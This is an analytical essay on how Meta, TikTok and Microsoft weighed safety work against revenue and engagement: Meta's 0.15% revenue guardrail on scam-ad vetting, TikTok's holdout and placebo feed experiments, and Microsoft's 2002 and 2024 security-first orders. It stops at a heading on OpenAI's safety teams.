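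In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods. If the share was still about 10% in early 2025, these ads brought in about $9 billion over six months, and the team could give up 1.5% of that, or about $135 million. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together brought in $67 million a month. Losing that revenue for two months would have used almost the whole allowance.

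Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give him some support. In October 2024 executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach to scams, and afterwards they decided to cut violating ads' share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Meta's total revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, so if violating ads had earned the same amount in both years, revenue growth alone would have reduced their share to roughly 8%. The remaining 0.7 percentage points needed to reach 7.3% are still more than four times the limit. Either the limit covered only part of Meta's enforcement, or managers expected to exceed it.

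But the manager also told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." A projection works as a limit if a manager tells the team to stay within it.

### Fines and the incentive to act

Meta expected regulators to penalize it for running scam ads, and one document put the likely penalties at up to $1 billion. In November 2024, staff wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to come from a well-known brand or public figure. They concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". They also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

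The comparison exaggerates what Meta gained by waiting, because when Meta blocks a scam ad, another advertiser can take the space, usually at a lower price. But even if replacement ads recovered 80% of the $7 billion a year, Meta would still lose $1.4 billion a year by removing the riskiest ads, more than the expected fines.

A fine also changes a company's behaviour only if the company can reduce it by behaving better. If Meta expects to owe $1 billion whether it removes a tenth of its scam ads or half of them, removing more only lowers its revenue. Taiwan instead set a fine for each ad. In 2024, its regulators told Meta that it would have to verify every advertiser's identity and pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

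Meta decided not to require the same checks worldwide, although staff thought it could introduce them in any country in less than six weeks. Staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, which is 32 times the vetting team's limit. Google, by contrast, said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

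Stone called verification "not a silver bullet", and Meta's tests partly support that view. Scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29% in places that required the checks, but Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. One country's rule therefore protects its own residents partly by exposing people elsewhere to more scam ads. Meta's staff recognised this as a reason to check advertisers everywhere.

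Most of the harm from a scam falls on its victims and never appears in Meta's accounts. Proposed rules would make Meta liable for users' losses in Europe and Britain, and its staff calculated that this liability could cost as much as $9.3 billion. Under such rules, a vetting team could count each scam it prevented as money saved for Meta. Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its internal ranking of legal, financial and other risks for 2025.

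### Advertisers in China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Staff calculated that about 19% of the 2024 total, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Most of the ads came through 11 large Chinese agencies, which resold access to smaller ones. Meta gave the large agencies special protection. If its software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

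In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with violating ads, and their share of Chinese revenue fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Late in 2024 the team was asked to pause its work, which a document attributed to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

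Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg said or what the change of strategy involved. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams and other serious harms everywhere, including in China. Such an order could lead subordinates to close a regional team to free up staff. But the share in China then almost doubled, and in February 2025 managers wrote that they would aim only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this decision was part of an effort to focus on the most serious risks worldwide.

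The fall and the later rise are fairly good evidence that the team's work had an effect, although Meta changed several things at once. Meta lifted the freeze to "unlock" revenue, but half of the $240 million a year in advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of these violations.

The team's success was also expensive. Ten percentage points of $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue in 2024, which is about seven times the limit in the February 2025 document. The document came after the pause, so it doesn't explain why the work stopped. But a team held to 0.15% could not have repeated the result unless other ads had replaced most of the lost revenue.

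A smaller case from May 2025 better illustrates how a limit works day to day. Staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of ads that broke Meta's rules in a month, mostly under the agencies' special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, and wanted to check first that the advertising growth staff would not object. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta eventually removed many dozens of accounts.

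### Meta's estimates and removal figures

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to share. Even if half of the estimated revenue came from legitimate ads, the rest would be about 5% of Meta's revenue, more than 30 times the 0.15% limit.

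He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 by early November, and that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit filed that December, objects that 134 million is tiny beside the 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads that Meta estimated it showed users every day. This comparison is misleading because the 15 billion almost certainly counts views, about four a day for each of Meta's 3.5 billion daily users, and a single ad can be viewed millions of times. For the same reason, the number of ads removed does not show how many people saw them before removal.

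The fall in reports is better evidence of progress, but people may also stop reporting if Meta does not act. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

### Lawsuits and rulings

The Virgin Islands complaint accuses Meta of deliberately profiting from fraud and misleading the public about its efforts to stop it. The complaint partly overlaps with the child-safety case that Meta settled in August 2026. Viconsortium (2026) reported that it seeks civil penalties, the surrender of profits and a court order. Its only evidence for the 0.15% limit is the November article. It also makes the article's findings sound worse by calling Meta's projected $16 billion of revenue "profits", and it misreads "violating revenue", Meta's term for income from ads that break its rules, as a wish not to "violate revenue".

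Santa Clara County in California sued on similar grounds in May 2026, alleging that Meta used "guardrails" to block anti-scam work that cost too much, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America filed a proposed class action in the District of Columbia. In June, Meta argued in *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the court had no jurisdiction and that the complaint stated no valid claim.

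Meta has won several cases brought by private plaintiffs. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the state-law claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Two similar suits, over nearly $30 million in losses, failed for the same reason (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). These rulings do not settle whether Meta tolerated fraud to protect its revenue, because they concern which law applies. In July, Facebook users asked a federal appeals court to let another scam-ad case proceed (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026).

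On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam advertising. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped advertisers design scam ads and aim them at the people most likely to respond. Stone called the suit "unfounded" and said it ignored the full range of Meta's work against scams. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that he cited the removal of more than 159 million scam ads and wider verification of advertisers. At the end of 2025, Stone had said that 70% of Meta's revenue came from verified advertisers, up from the 55% that internal documents gave for 2024.

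The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. That is 25 times the most Meta's staff had expected to pay in fines for scam ads, though the case was not about scams.

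## TikTok's tests of safety changes against engagement

Staff at TikTok, the video app that ByteDance of China launched abroad in 2017, worked under limits on lost viewing time, much as Meta's vetting team worked under a limit on lost revenue. In September 2021, they sought approval for a dashboard that would show users how long they had spent on the app. The request included a "guardrail" that minors' time on the app could fall by at most 5%. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), from its lawsuit against TikTok, quotes this part of the request and attributes the limit to leaders who included the global head of research and development.

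This is a cap rule with a written number. Staff did not expect to come near the cap, because the dashboard was "only improving awareness". In the same year, TikTok changed its recommendations in a way that could have reduced viewing much more than the dashboard, and it kept millions of people on the old version to find out whether it did.

### The 10% who kept the old feed

TikTok's main feed picks videos partly based on what a user has watched, so someone who lingers on sad videos may get more and more of them. Staff called this a filter bubble. In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when watched repeatedly. Two senators complained in a letter published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) that TikTok had not disclosed that about 10% of American users, some 15 million people, would go without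 the protection.

The public learned of this holdout group in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek described a confidential TikTok document from March 2023, as summarised in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok ran the test for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", meaning how much people keep using the app. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), a follow-up article by the Bloomberg reporter, quoted the document's explanation that staff had sought "a delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure how the change affected core metrics, such as the number of people using the app each day.

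TikTok compiled the document only after Businessweek had asked about teenagers' safety. It concerned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok randomly assigned his account to the group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. They wrote that the protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

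The protection was meant for material like the 73%. The roughly 750 rule-breaking videos indicate a separate failure, since TikTok's rules forbid them in either version of the feed. One account is not enough to tell whether the new feed would have saved him. TikTok could have estimated what that feed would have shown him by looking at similar accounts among the other 90%, but it has published no such comparison.

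It is also unclear whether TikTok took the protection away from these users or never gave it to them. The difference matters because removing an existing safeguard is harder to defend than delaying a new one. Carville wrote that the company switched the protection off, but TikTok said in a court filing that some traffic in its tests "continued to receive the original experience", according to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026).

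In the same filing, TikTok denied that such tests make the app less safe for the people in them. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to see how they work in the real world. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to her lawsuit, but she attributed the new claims to the Businessweek report, so her complaint is not an independent source for them.

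Nobody has publicly identified who approved the group, so it is not publicly known whether TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, had any part in the decision. In a letter, the senators asked TikTok to provide names, dates, any risk assessment and the reason for including minors by 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test* pointed out that the letter had no subpoena power, so TikTok could decline to answer.

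### The case for withholding a safety change

If a company gives a change to everyone, it can only compare use before and after, and use also shifts with school holidays, news and other launches. Keeping a holdout group without the change lets the company separate the change's effect from most of those influences. The comparison can also show that a protection doesn't work, which matters because a useless safeguard may reassure parents and delay a better one. A company that runs the comparison for long enough may keep a safety change that seemed to reduce use at first, as YouTube did when it demoted tabloid videos.

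Medical researchers accept similar reasoning only under certain conditions. Doctors should be uncertain which treatment is better, patients normally have to consent, and in large trials an independent committee can stop the study early if one group is clearly doing worse. TikTok told the public nothing about the group in its test, and no published account mentions a rule for ending the test early. More than a year passed between Nasca's death and the review of his account, which suggests that nobody was checking for group members whose feeds had become dangerous.

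It is harder to judge how uncertain TikTok was about the change. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* contrasted the 90/10 split with Google's habit of trying new features on a small group first. Giving the change to nearly everyone suggests that TikTok already thought it promising. In TikTok's defence, the same commentary said that engagement may have been only one consideration and that people on the new feed probably saw depressing videos too. If the new feed barely helped, the 15 million people who missed it lost little.

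TikTok could test that defence by publishing how much harmful material each group saw, as the senators asked it to do. The quoted passages mention daily users and core metrics but no measure of harm, although TikTok may have tracked that too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that has compared court documents with the companies' public risk assessments, found that platforms track such risks carefully but rarely publish the figures.

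### How large a group TikTok needed

According to Stanciuc, TikTok's own document recommended keeping such groups below 1% of users and limiting them to seven days. The rule of thumb used earlier for YouTube's experiments, adjusted for groups of unequal size, gives a rough estimate of what the larger group added. The estimate assumes that use varies between people by about as much as the average, and that TikTok had 150 million American users.

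| Holdout group | People left out | Smallest change in average use it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | about 0.08% |
| 1% | 1.5 million | about 0.23% |

YouTube's engineers looked for gains of 0.2%, and even the smaller group would have given nearly enough precision to detect gains that small. The other 13.5 million people would have helped TikTok only with detecting very small changes in use.

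TikTok could have measured the protection itself with far fewer users. If 1% of users on the old feed fell into a run of harmful videos, and the new feed cut that share by a fifth, a test with about 40,000 users in each group would detect the difference. For a rarer harm that affects one user in 10,000, detecting the same reduction would take about four million users in each group. TikTok could have justified a large test group by the rarity of the harm, but the explanation its staff wrote down was about daily users.

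Massachusetts cites an estimate that TikTok had 18.9 million American users under 18 in 2022. If TikTok selected the group at random from users of all ages, about 1.9 million of them were in it. Excluding them would have made the group an eighth smaller and hardly affected the precision of the results. It would also have left TikTok without evidence about teenagers, but TikTok could have gotten that evidence from a much smaller number of them.

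A company that follows the advice to stop a test after seven days may drop a safety change that would have reduced engagement only temporarily. It could avoid this by judging the change by people's exposure to harmful videos, which shows up quickly, or by rotating people through the group without the change so that each waits only a week for it. Rotation would miss effects that build up in one person over months.

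### The 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok announced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. After an hour, TikTok showed them a message that suggested closing the app and gave the passcode, 1234, for continuing. Massachusetts alleges that TikTok decided against having users choose their own passcode because it would have added too much "friction". Teenagers could also turn the limit off.

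OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that in an A/B test, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from around 108.5 minutes a day to 107. This was a 1.4% fall, or about 3% of the reduction needed to reach the advertised hour. The test showed that the tool hardly worked, but the states allege that TikTok did not revisit the design afterwards.

These figures became public by accident. Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint whose redacted text readers could recover, and a judge then sealed it, according to Tech Policy Press. Massachusetts's complaint describes the same result with the numbers redacted, so it supports the account of a negligible effect but does not confirm the figures.

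An internal TikTok presentation from January 2023 listed three measures of success for the tool. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and Massachusetts says that none was a reduction in teenagers' time on TikTok. In a separate comment on TikTok's screen-time features, a product manager wrote that the "goal is not to reduce the time spent". OPB's report attributes both quotations to one employee. This doesn't change their substance, but the presentation is better evidence of company policy than the product manager's comment.

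The tool also had a guardrail that required the team to revisit the design if teenagers' daily use dropped by more than a certain amount (the state had to redact the figure). A failure to reduce use did not trigger a review. If the dashboard's 5% limit had applied, the tool could have cut use by about five minutes a day, more than three times what it achieved. The limit may therefore not have constrained the final version, though it could have discouraged staff from proposing a stronger one.

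TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). He listed the screen-time limit among safety features that TikTok had launched voluntarily.

Massachusetts also says that a digital well-being team had given high priority to a feed that did not use personal data to choose videos, and expected it to reduce compulsive use. According to the state, Chew himself "blocked" the feed on the advice of legal and monetisation staff because of a "negative business impact". The state quotes only fragments here and connects them to Chew in its own words. The fear of losing business was realistic, though, since chronological feeds had reduced use of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election experiments.

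TikTok ran a narrower test on beauty filters, which its researchers had linked to poor body image among teenage girls. When it removed one filter from live video, viewers' engagement fell and creators broadcast less. Massachusetts alleges that TikTok kept the filters for this reason. (The state amended its complaint in July 2026, as MLex's *TikTok hit with amended complaint by Massachusetts over addictive design* (2026) reported, so the 2025 text is not its final version of these claims.)

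### A reset button that did nothing

TikTok also offered users a way out of a filter bubble with Refresh, a feature introduced in 2023 that promised a feed like a new user's. In an internal chat in May 2022, the director of product management for privacy and responsibility described worries about its effect on the business. Staff were to find ways to "add friction to the user experience that might limit adoption", such as extra steps. The reset lasted for only 200 videos, less than half a day's viewing for someone who watches 540 videos a day. After that, the algorithm again used the person's earlier history.

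In October 2026 a judge unsealed New York's allegation that some users had pressed the button to reset their feeds and received no reset. Jones (2026) reported in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that TikTok selected thousands of people, including children, for these "ghost" tests. They believed that the feature was on while their feeds stayed the same.

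Before the tests went ahead, a product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and wrote, "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." The manager also warned that users might find the test misleading. According to New York's allegations, as Jones reported them, TikTok nevertheless ran such tests repeatedly in 2023, comparing how long people stayed and how much advertising revenue they brought in. It is unclear from the reported allegations who overruled the manager or whether the objection reached an executive.

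In August 2025 RNZ (2025) reported on a video, unsealed in North Carolina's lawsuit, in which other current and former employees worried about the algorithm's effect on young people's mental health. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that keeping young users safe is a priority. In September 2026 it settled with Alabama for up to $300 million, so the first state case due for trial ended without a jury verdict.

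The placebo tests are harder to justify than the holdout group. Unlike the 15 million people in that group, these users had tried to change what they saw, and TikTok let them think they had succeeded. There was a statistical reason to use a placebo, since people who press a reset button differ from those who don't, and the fairest comparison is between people who all pressed it. Offering the button to only some users would be honest, but if just 1% of them pressed it, the average effect across everyone offered it would be a hundred times weaker, and detecting it would take about 10,000 times as many people.

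TikTok could have kept the comparison fair without deceiving anyone. It could have told some users that their reset would begin in a week and used them as the comparison group until then. Any of them in distress would have known to look for help elsewhere or stop watching.

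## Microsoft's two orders to put security first

In 2002 and again in 2024, Microsoft's leaders told the whole company to put security ahead of new features. Security means protecting Microsoft's software, and the data that customers keep on its computers, from attackers. These orders were broader than the emergency change Zuckerberg made in November 2020 to limit false claims about the election, and Facebook later reversed that change. Microsoft's 2024 order followed a government review which concluded that the company had drifted away from the 2002 order.

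### The memo of 2002

Bill Gates took an interest in how programmers create security flaws while attackers were breaking into Windows computers around the world. In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, spent two hours explaining the subject to him and gave him *Writing Secure Code*, a book Howard had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Craig Mundie, the chief technical officer, wanted the company to focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices, and that Gates agreed.

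On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every full-time employee. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he told them, "we need to choose security." If a feature might compromise someone's privacy, "that problem gets solved first." Gates applied this veto rule to every stage of development and every kind of software. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, gave his title as chairman and chief software architect. Steve Ballmer was chief executive by then, though some later accounts give Gates that title. Gates's actual role probably suited the purpose better, because he directed the design of the products.

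Trustworthy Computing was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top. *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a USENIX lecture slide from the time, cites a *New York Times* report that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February and take security training. That is about 580 person-years of work, roughly 35 times what Facebook put into live video during the 2016 lockdown, not counting overtime. By April, Directions on Microsoft (2002) was warning that the effort might delay the next round of products. Microsoft could have gotten good publicity without halting development, which suggests that it also wanted to improve security.

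The Register mocked Gates for praising a safety change to the Outlook email program, which Microsoft had made only after years of public humiliation. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) that progress towards trustworthy software is much harder to measure than progress on features or speed, a problem Microsoft still has.

Microsoft put the memo into practice through the Security Development Lifecycle, which it made mandatory in 2004. Teams had to work out how an attacker might misuse a design, test the software for flaws, and pass a final security review before release. If the reviewer and the product team could not agree, the product did not ship unless senior executives settled the matter. Executives could therefore overrule the reviewer, so how strictly the rule was enforced depended on them.

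By 2012, security experts inside and outside Microsoft thought Windows had become significantly harder to break into, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former member of the company's security response team, who had worked there before and after the memo, credited it with a transformation. Expert judgement may be a better guide than a count of known flaws, which rises whenever more people look for them. But it can't separate the memo's effect from that of ten years of other changes in software and hardware.

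### A warning during the race for cloud customers

Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, said he discovered a weakness in 2016 while researching an attack on a large technology company. The weakness affected a widely used product that helps organisations log their staff in. Harris told ProPublica that he pleaded with Microsoft for several years to fix it, and that colleagues said they would work on a long-term alternative.

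The federal government was about to invest heavily in cloud computing, and Microsoft wanted the business. Harris recalled one product leader telling him that acknowledging the flaw could hurt the company's chances. Microsoft stood to lose a multibillion-dollar deal and perhaps its position in the cloud market. Russian hackers later used the flaw in the SolarWinds attack, which investigators discovered in 2020 and which was named after the software company whose updates the hackers had tampered with.

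In 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the SolarWinds attackers had not exploited a flaw in anything Microsoft made. ProPublica's *The Big Story* (2024) contrasted this statement with Harris's account. When ProPublica asked about the warnings, Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that it had reviewed the issue several times and reached the same view as the rest of the industry.

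The technical part of that reply is arguable. The weakness helped attackers who had already broken into a customer's network, so a reviewer could in good faith have rated it less urgent than a flaw that lets attackers break in. The reply does not address the alleged motive. The evidence for that motive is mostly what Harris, a critic of the company, remembers colleagues telling him, but the commercial pressure he describes was real.

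If he is right, the case also exposes a gap in Gates's rule, which covered conflicts between security and features but not between security and sales. Harris's fix conflicted with a sale because making it meant admitting to a buyer that the product had a problem.

### The email intrusion of 2023

In May and June 2023 hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the US government, linked the hackers to China.

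The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the break-in to a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to confirm that someone had logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage, before it had finished an automatic system, so the old key stayed valid. A separate flaw let the key, which was intended for consumer accounts, open government and business accounts too. When the Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

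The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the theft. It had paid for a premium licence with detailed access logs and had written its own alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", to monitor them. British victims did not have these logs, which made it harder for their government to verify what Microsoft told it. The Board said that providers, "including Microsoft until recently", had sold this kind of logging as part of a paid package, and that the practice should stop. This is the plainest conflict between security and revenue that the Board described, because customers had to pay extra for the logs they needed to detect a theft.

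In September 2023, Microsoft also published a likely explanation for the theft. It soon realised that it lacked evidence for this explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board was right to disagree, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also have believed it knew what to fix.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate". It quoted Gates's memo and found that the company "has drifted away from this ethos". These findings are inferences from a series of decisions, since the Board did not publish a survey of employees or internal arguments about growth. It also compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, relying partly on what those companies told it in meetings, and they may have described themselves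 favorably. But the main facts do not depend on the comparison, and Microsoft later accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, according to WFDD's *Whistleblower tells ProPublica about Microsoft's cybersecurity lapses*.

### Nadella's order

Microsoft had already begun to respond by launching the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. The announcement credited the company's existing tools with having "driven an embedded security culture across our company" (Microsoft, 2023). Two months later, Microsoft disclosed that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had been reading its corporate email. They had entered through an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password (TechTarget, *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*).

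The Board published its report in April 2024. That month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that security would come "before all other features and investments", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May he wrote to employees in *Prioritizing security above all else*, giving them a rule for any conflict between security and another priority: "Do security." He added that in some cases this would mean putting security ahead of releasing new features or supporting old systems.

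Nadella's rule is broader than Gates's, since "another priority" could be a contract, an outage or a deadline. His mention of old systems fits the 2016 key and the Russian hackers' test account. He also said Microsoft would consider security when hiring and rewarding staff, and Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) confirmed that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones.

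In August 2024 Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, according to GeekWire. An engineer who spends a quarter on a security fix can therefore list it under a required heading. Facebook's integrity staff never seem to have had this advantage. By September Microsoft had appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers, each responsible for a group of products such as Azure (its cloud service) or gaming, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

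Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a summary of its latest progress report, credits the deputies with driving accountability and mentions a central register of risks. It does not mention a power to stop releases, which matters most for a launch rule. Deputies may have that power in practice, or they may have to persuade a product's managers, as safety staff do elsewhere.

The Board had advised Microsoft to consider holding back new features across its cloud services and other products until security had substantially improved, so that feature work and security work would not compete for staff. Nadella did not halt development. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* therefore dismissed the company's claim to the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, contrasting it with the stoppage of 2002 and noting Microsoft's "mad rush to spread AI everywhere".

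Microsoft's claim holds up better when measured in labour. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) said the effort equalled 34,000 full-time engineers. *Securing our future* (2025) repeated that number in April 2025 and gave the period as 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years, more than 50 times the labour in the planned stoppage of 2002. The initiative was almost 11 months old when Microsoft first gave the figure, so the later report apparently repeated the total without adding the months in between. Outsiders cannot check which work Microsoft counted. Unlike extra labour, a halt also removes the competing deadline, so no team has to choose between meeting it and improving security.

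### What the progress reports measure

CIO Dive reported that in April 2025 Microsoft was close to completing five of its 28 objectives and had made significant progress on 11. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. The number finished or nearly finished rose from five to six in 15 months. If there are still 28 objectives, Microsoft has not reported significant progress on the other ten. This pace would be slow for an effort of that size if the targets had stayed the same, but the company says it keeps revising the work as threats change, so a team may have faced a stricter target in 2026 than in 2025.

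Some of the other published numbers measure activity. More than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory security training, but that is weak evidence about the choices they made afterwards. Microsoft also fixed more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. That is useful work, but the total could be large either because the company had become better at finding flaws or because it had many of them.

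Coverage figures are more informative because each describes a route that attackers can no longer easily use. By July 2026, a strong form of multifactor authentication protected 99.97% of user-device combinations at Microsoft. The company had also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused apps. These measures address weaknesses like the one the Russian hackers used. But an attacker needs only one exception, and out of a million combinations, 300 would still lack this protection. A count of users and devices might also miss a forgotten test account.

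Microsoft's July summary gives no figures for breaches. Microsoft could have reported, without naming victims, how many serious intrusions it had suffered, how many customers each affected, who noticed each one first, and how long that took. In 2023 the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer. If Microsoft now finds intruders itself within days, that would be strong evidence of improvement.

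Even a record of breaches would take years to show whether security had improved. If a company averaged one major intrusion a year and its security did not improve, it would still have a 37% chance of having none in a given year and a 14% chance of having none for two years in a row.

In July 2025, hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after a first fix proved incomplete. Microsoft linked some of the groups involved to the Chinese state. The victims ran SharePoint on their own servers, so the attacks are better evidence of the quality of an older product than of the security of Microsoft's cloud. They also do not prove that the initiative failed, since nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

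Microsoft's executive pay has the same limitation as its reports. The security part depends on plans and milestones, so in principle executives could earn it in a year with a serious breach. There is a case for this, because a bonus that depended on breaches would punish bad luck and give executives a reason to disclose less, which is a real danger at a company that took six months to correct its account of a stolen key. But the current arrangement rewards them for completing a list even if it was the wrong list. In September 2026, Microsoft's leaders said they were seeing results (Geller, 2026, *Accountability, oversight and AI*), but part of their own pay depended on the programme they were judging.

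### Why the order needed repeating

The best-documented explanation is that Microsoft's business changed but the rule did not. In 2002 the company mostly sold packaged software, and a review before release could catch a flaw before it reached customers. A cloud service runs continuously, and the 2016 key was not part of any launch in 2023, so a reviewer had nothing to block. Preventing that intrusion required someone responsible for the old system and a deadline for retiring it, or at least an automatic warning about ageing keys, which the Board noted that Microsoft had lacked. The company partly accepted this explanation in November 2023, when it cited the move from packaged software to cloud services as one reason to change its approach to security.

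The conflicts had changed too. After an outage, Microsoft stopped replacing keys by hand. Gates's memo had asked staff to look for ways to protect data "and minimize downtime", so an engineer who put off a risky key change to avoid another outage could have believed they were following the memo.

The authority behind Gates's order may also have faded after he gave up his daily role in 2008. In September 2014, seven months after Nadella became chief executive, Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group during a round of layoffs and moved the remaining staff into its cloud and legal divisions. It is unclear whether they lost influence, as it was when Facebook dispersed its Civic Integrity team. The Board did not list the reorganisation among its reasons for finding Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

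The measurement problem Schneier describes probably made all of this worse. Managers can count the customers a new feature brings in, but not the break-ins that security work prevents. After several years without a public disaster, further security work looks less valuable than it is, and staff can stop following the old memo without anyone overruling it.

Nadella's order has some protection against this because it ties security to performance reviews and executive pay, both of which are decided every year. But Microsoft could drop the security requirement. It has since dropped diversity and inclusion as a required part of employee reviews, according to People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*.

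In February 2026, Nadella announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that Hayete Gallot, an executive from Google Cloud, would replace Charlie Bell, who had run the initiative. The two priorities were security and quality. Calling security a core priority is milder than putting it "above all else", although this is only one message and better quality should also mean fewer flaws.

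By July Gallot had replaced at least eight executives who had reported to Bell, and the division had cut several hundred jobs, according to TMTPost's *微软安全部门裁员数百人*, a brief Chinese-language news item. Microsoft also sells security products, and PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) describes its security business as developing more AI tools and cutting back on some older ones. The effect of the cuts on Microsoft's own defences depends on how many of the lost jobs involved protecting the company rather than building products for it to sell.

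## OpenAI's safety teams and the growth of ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

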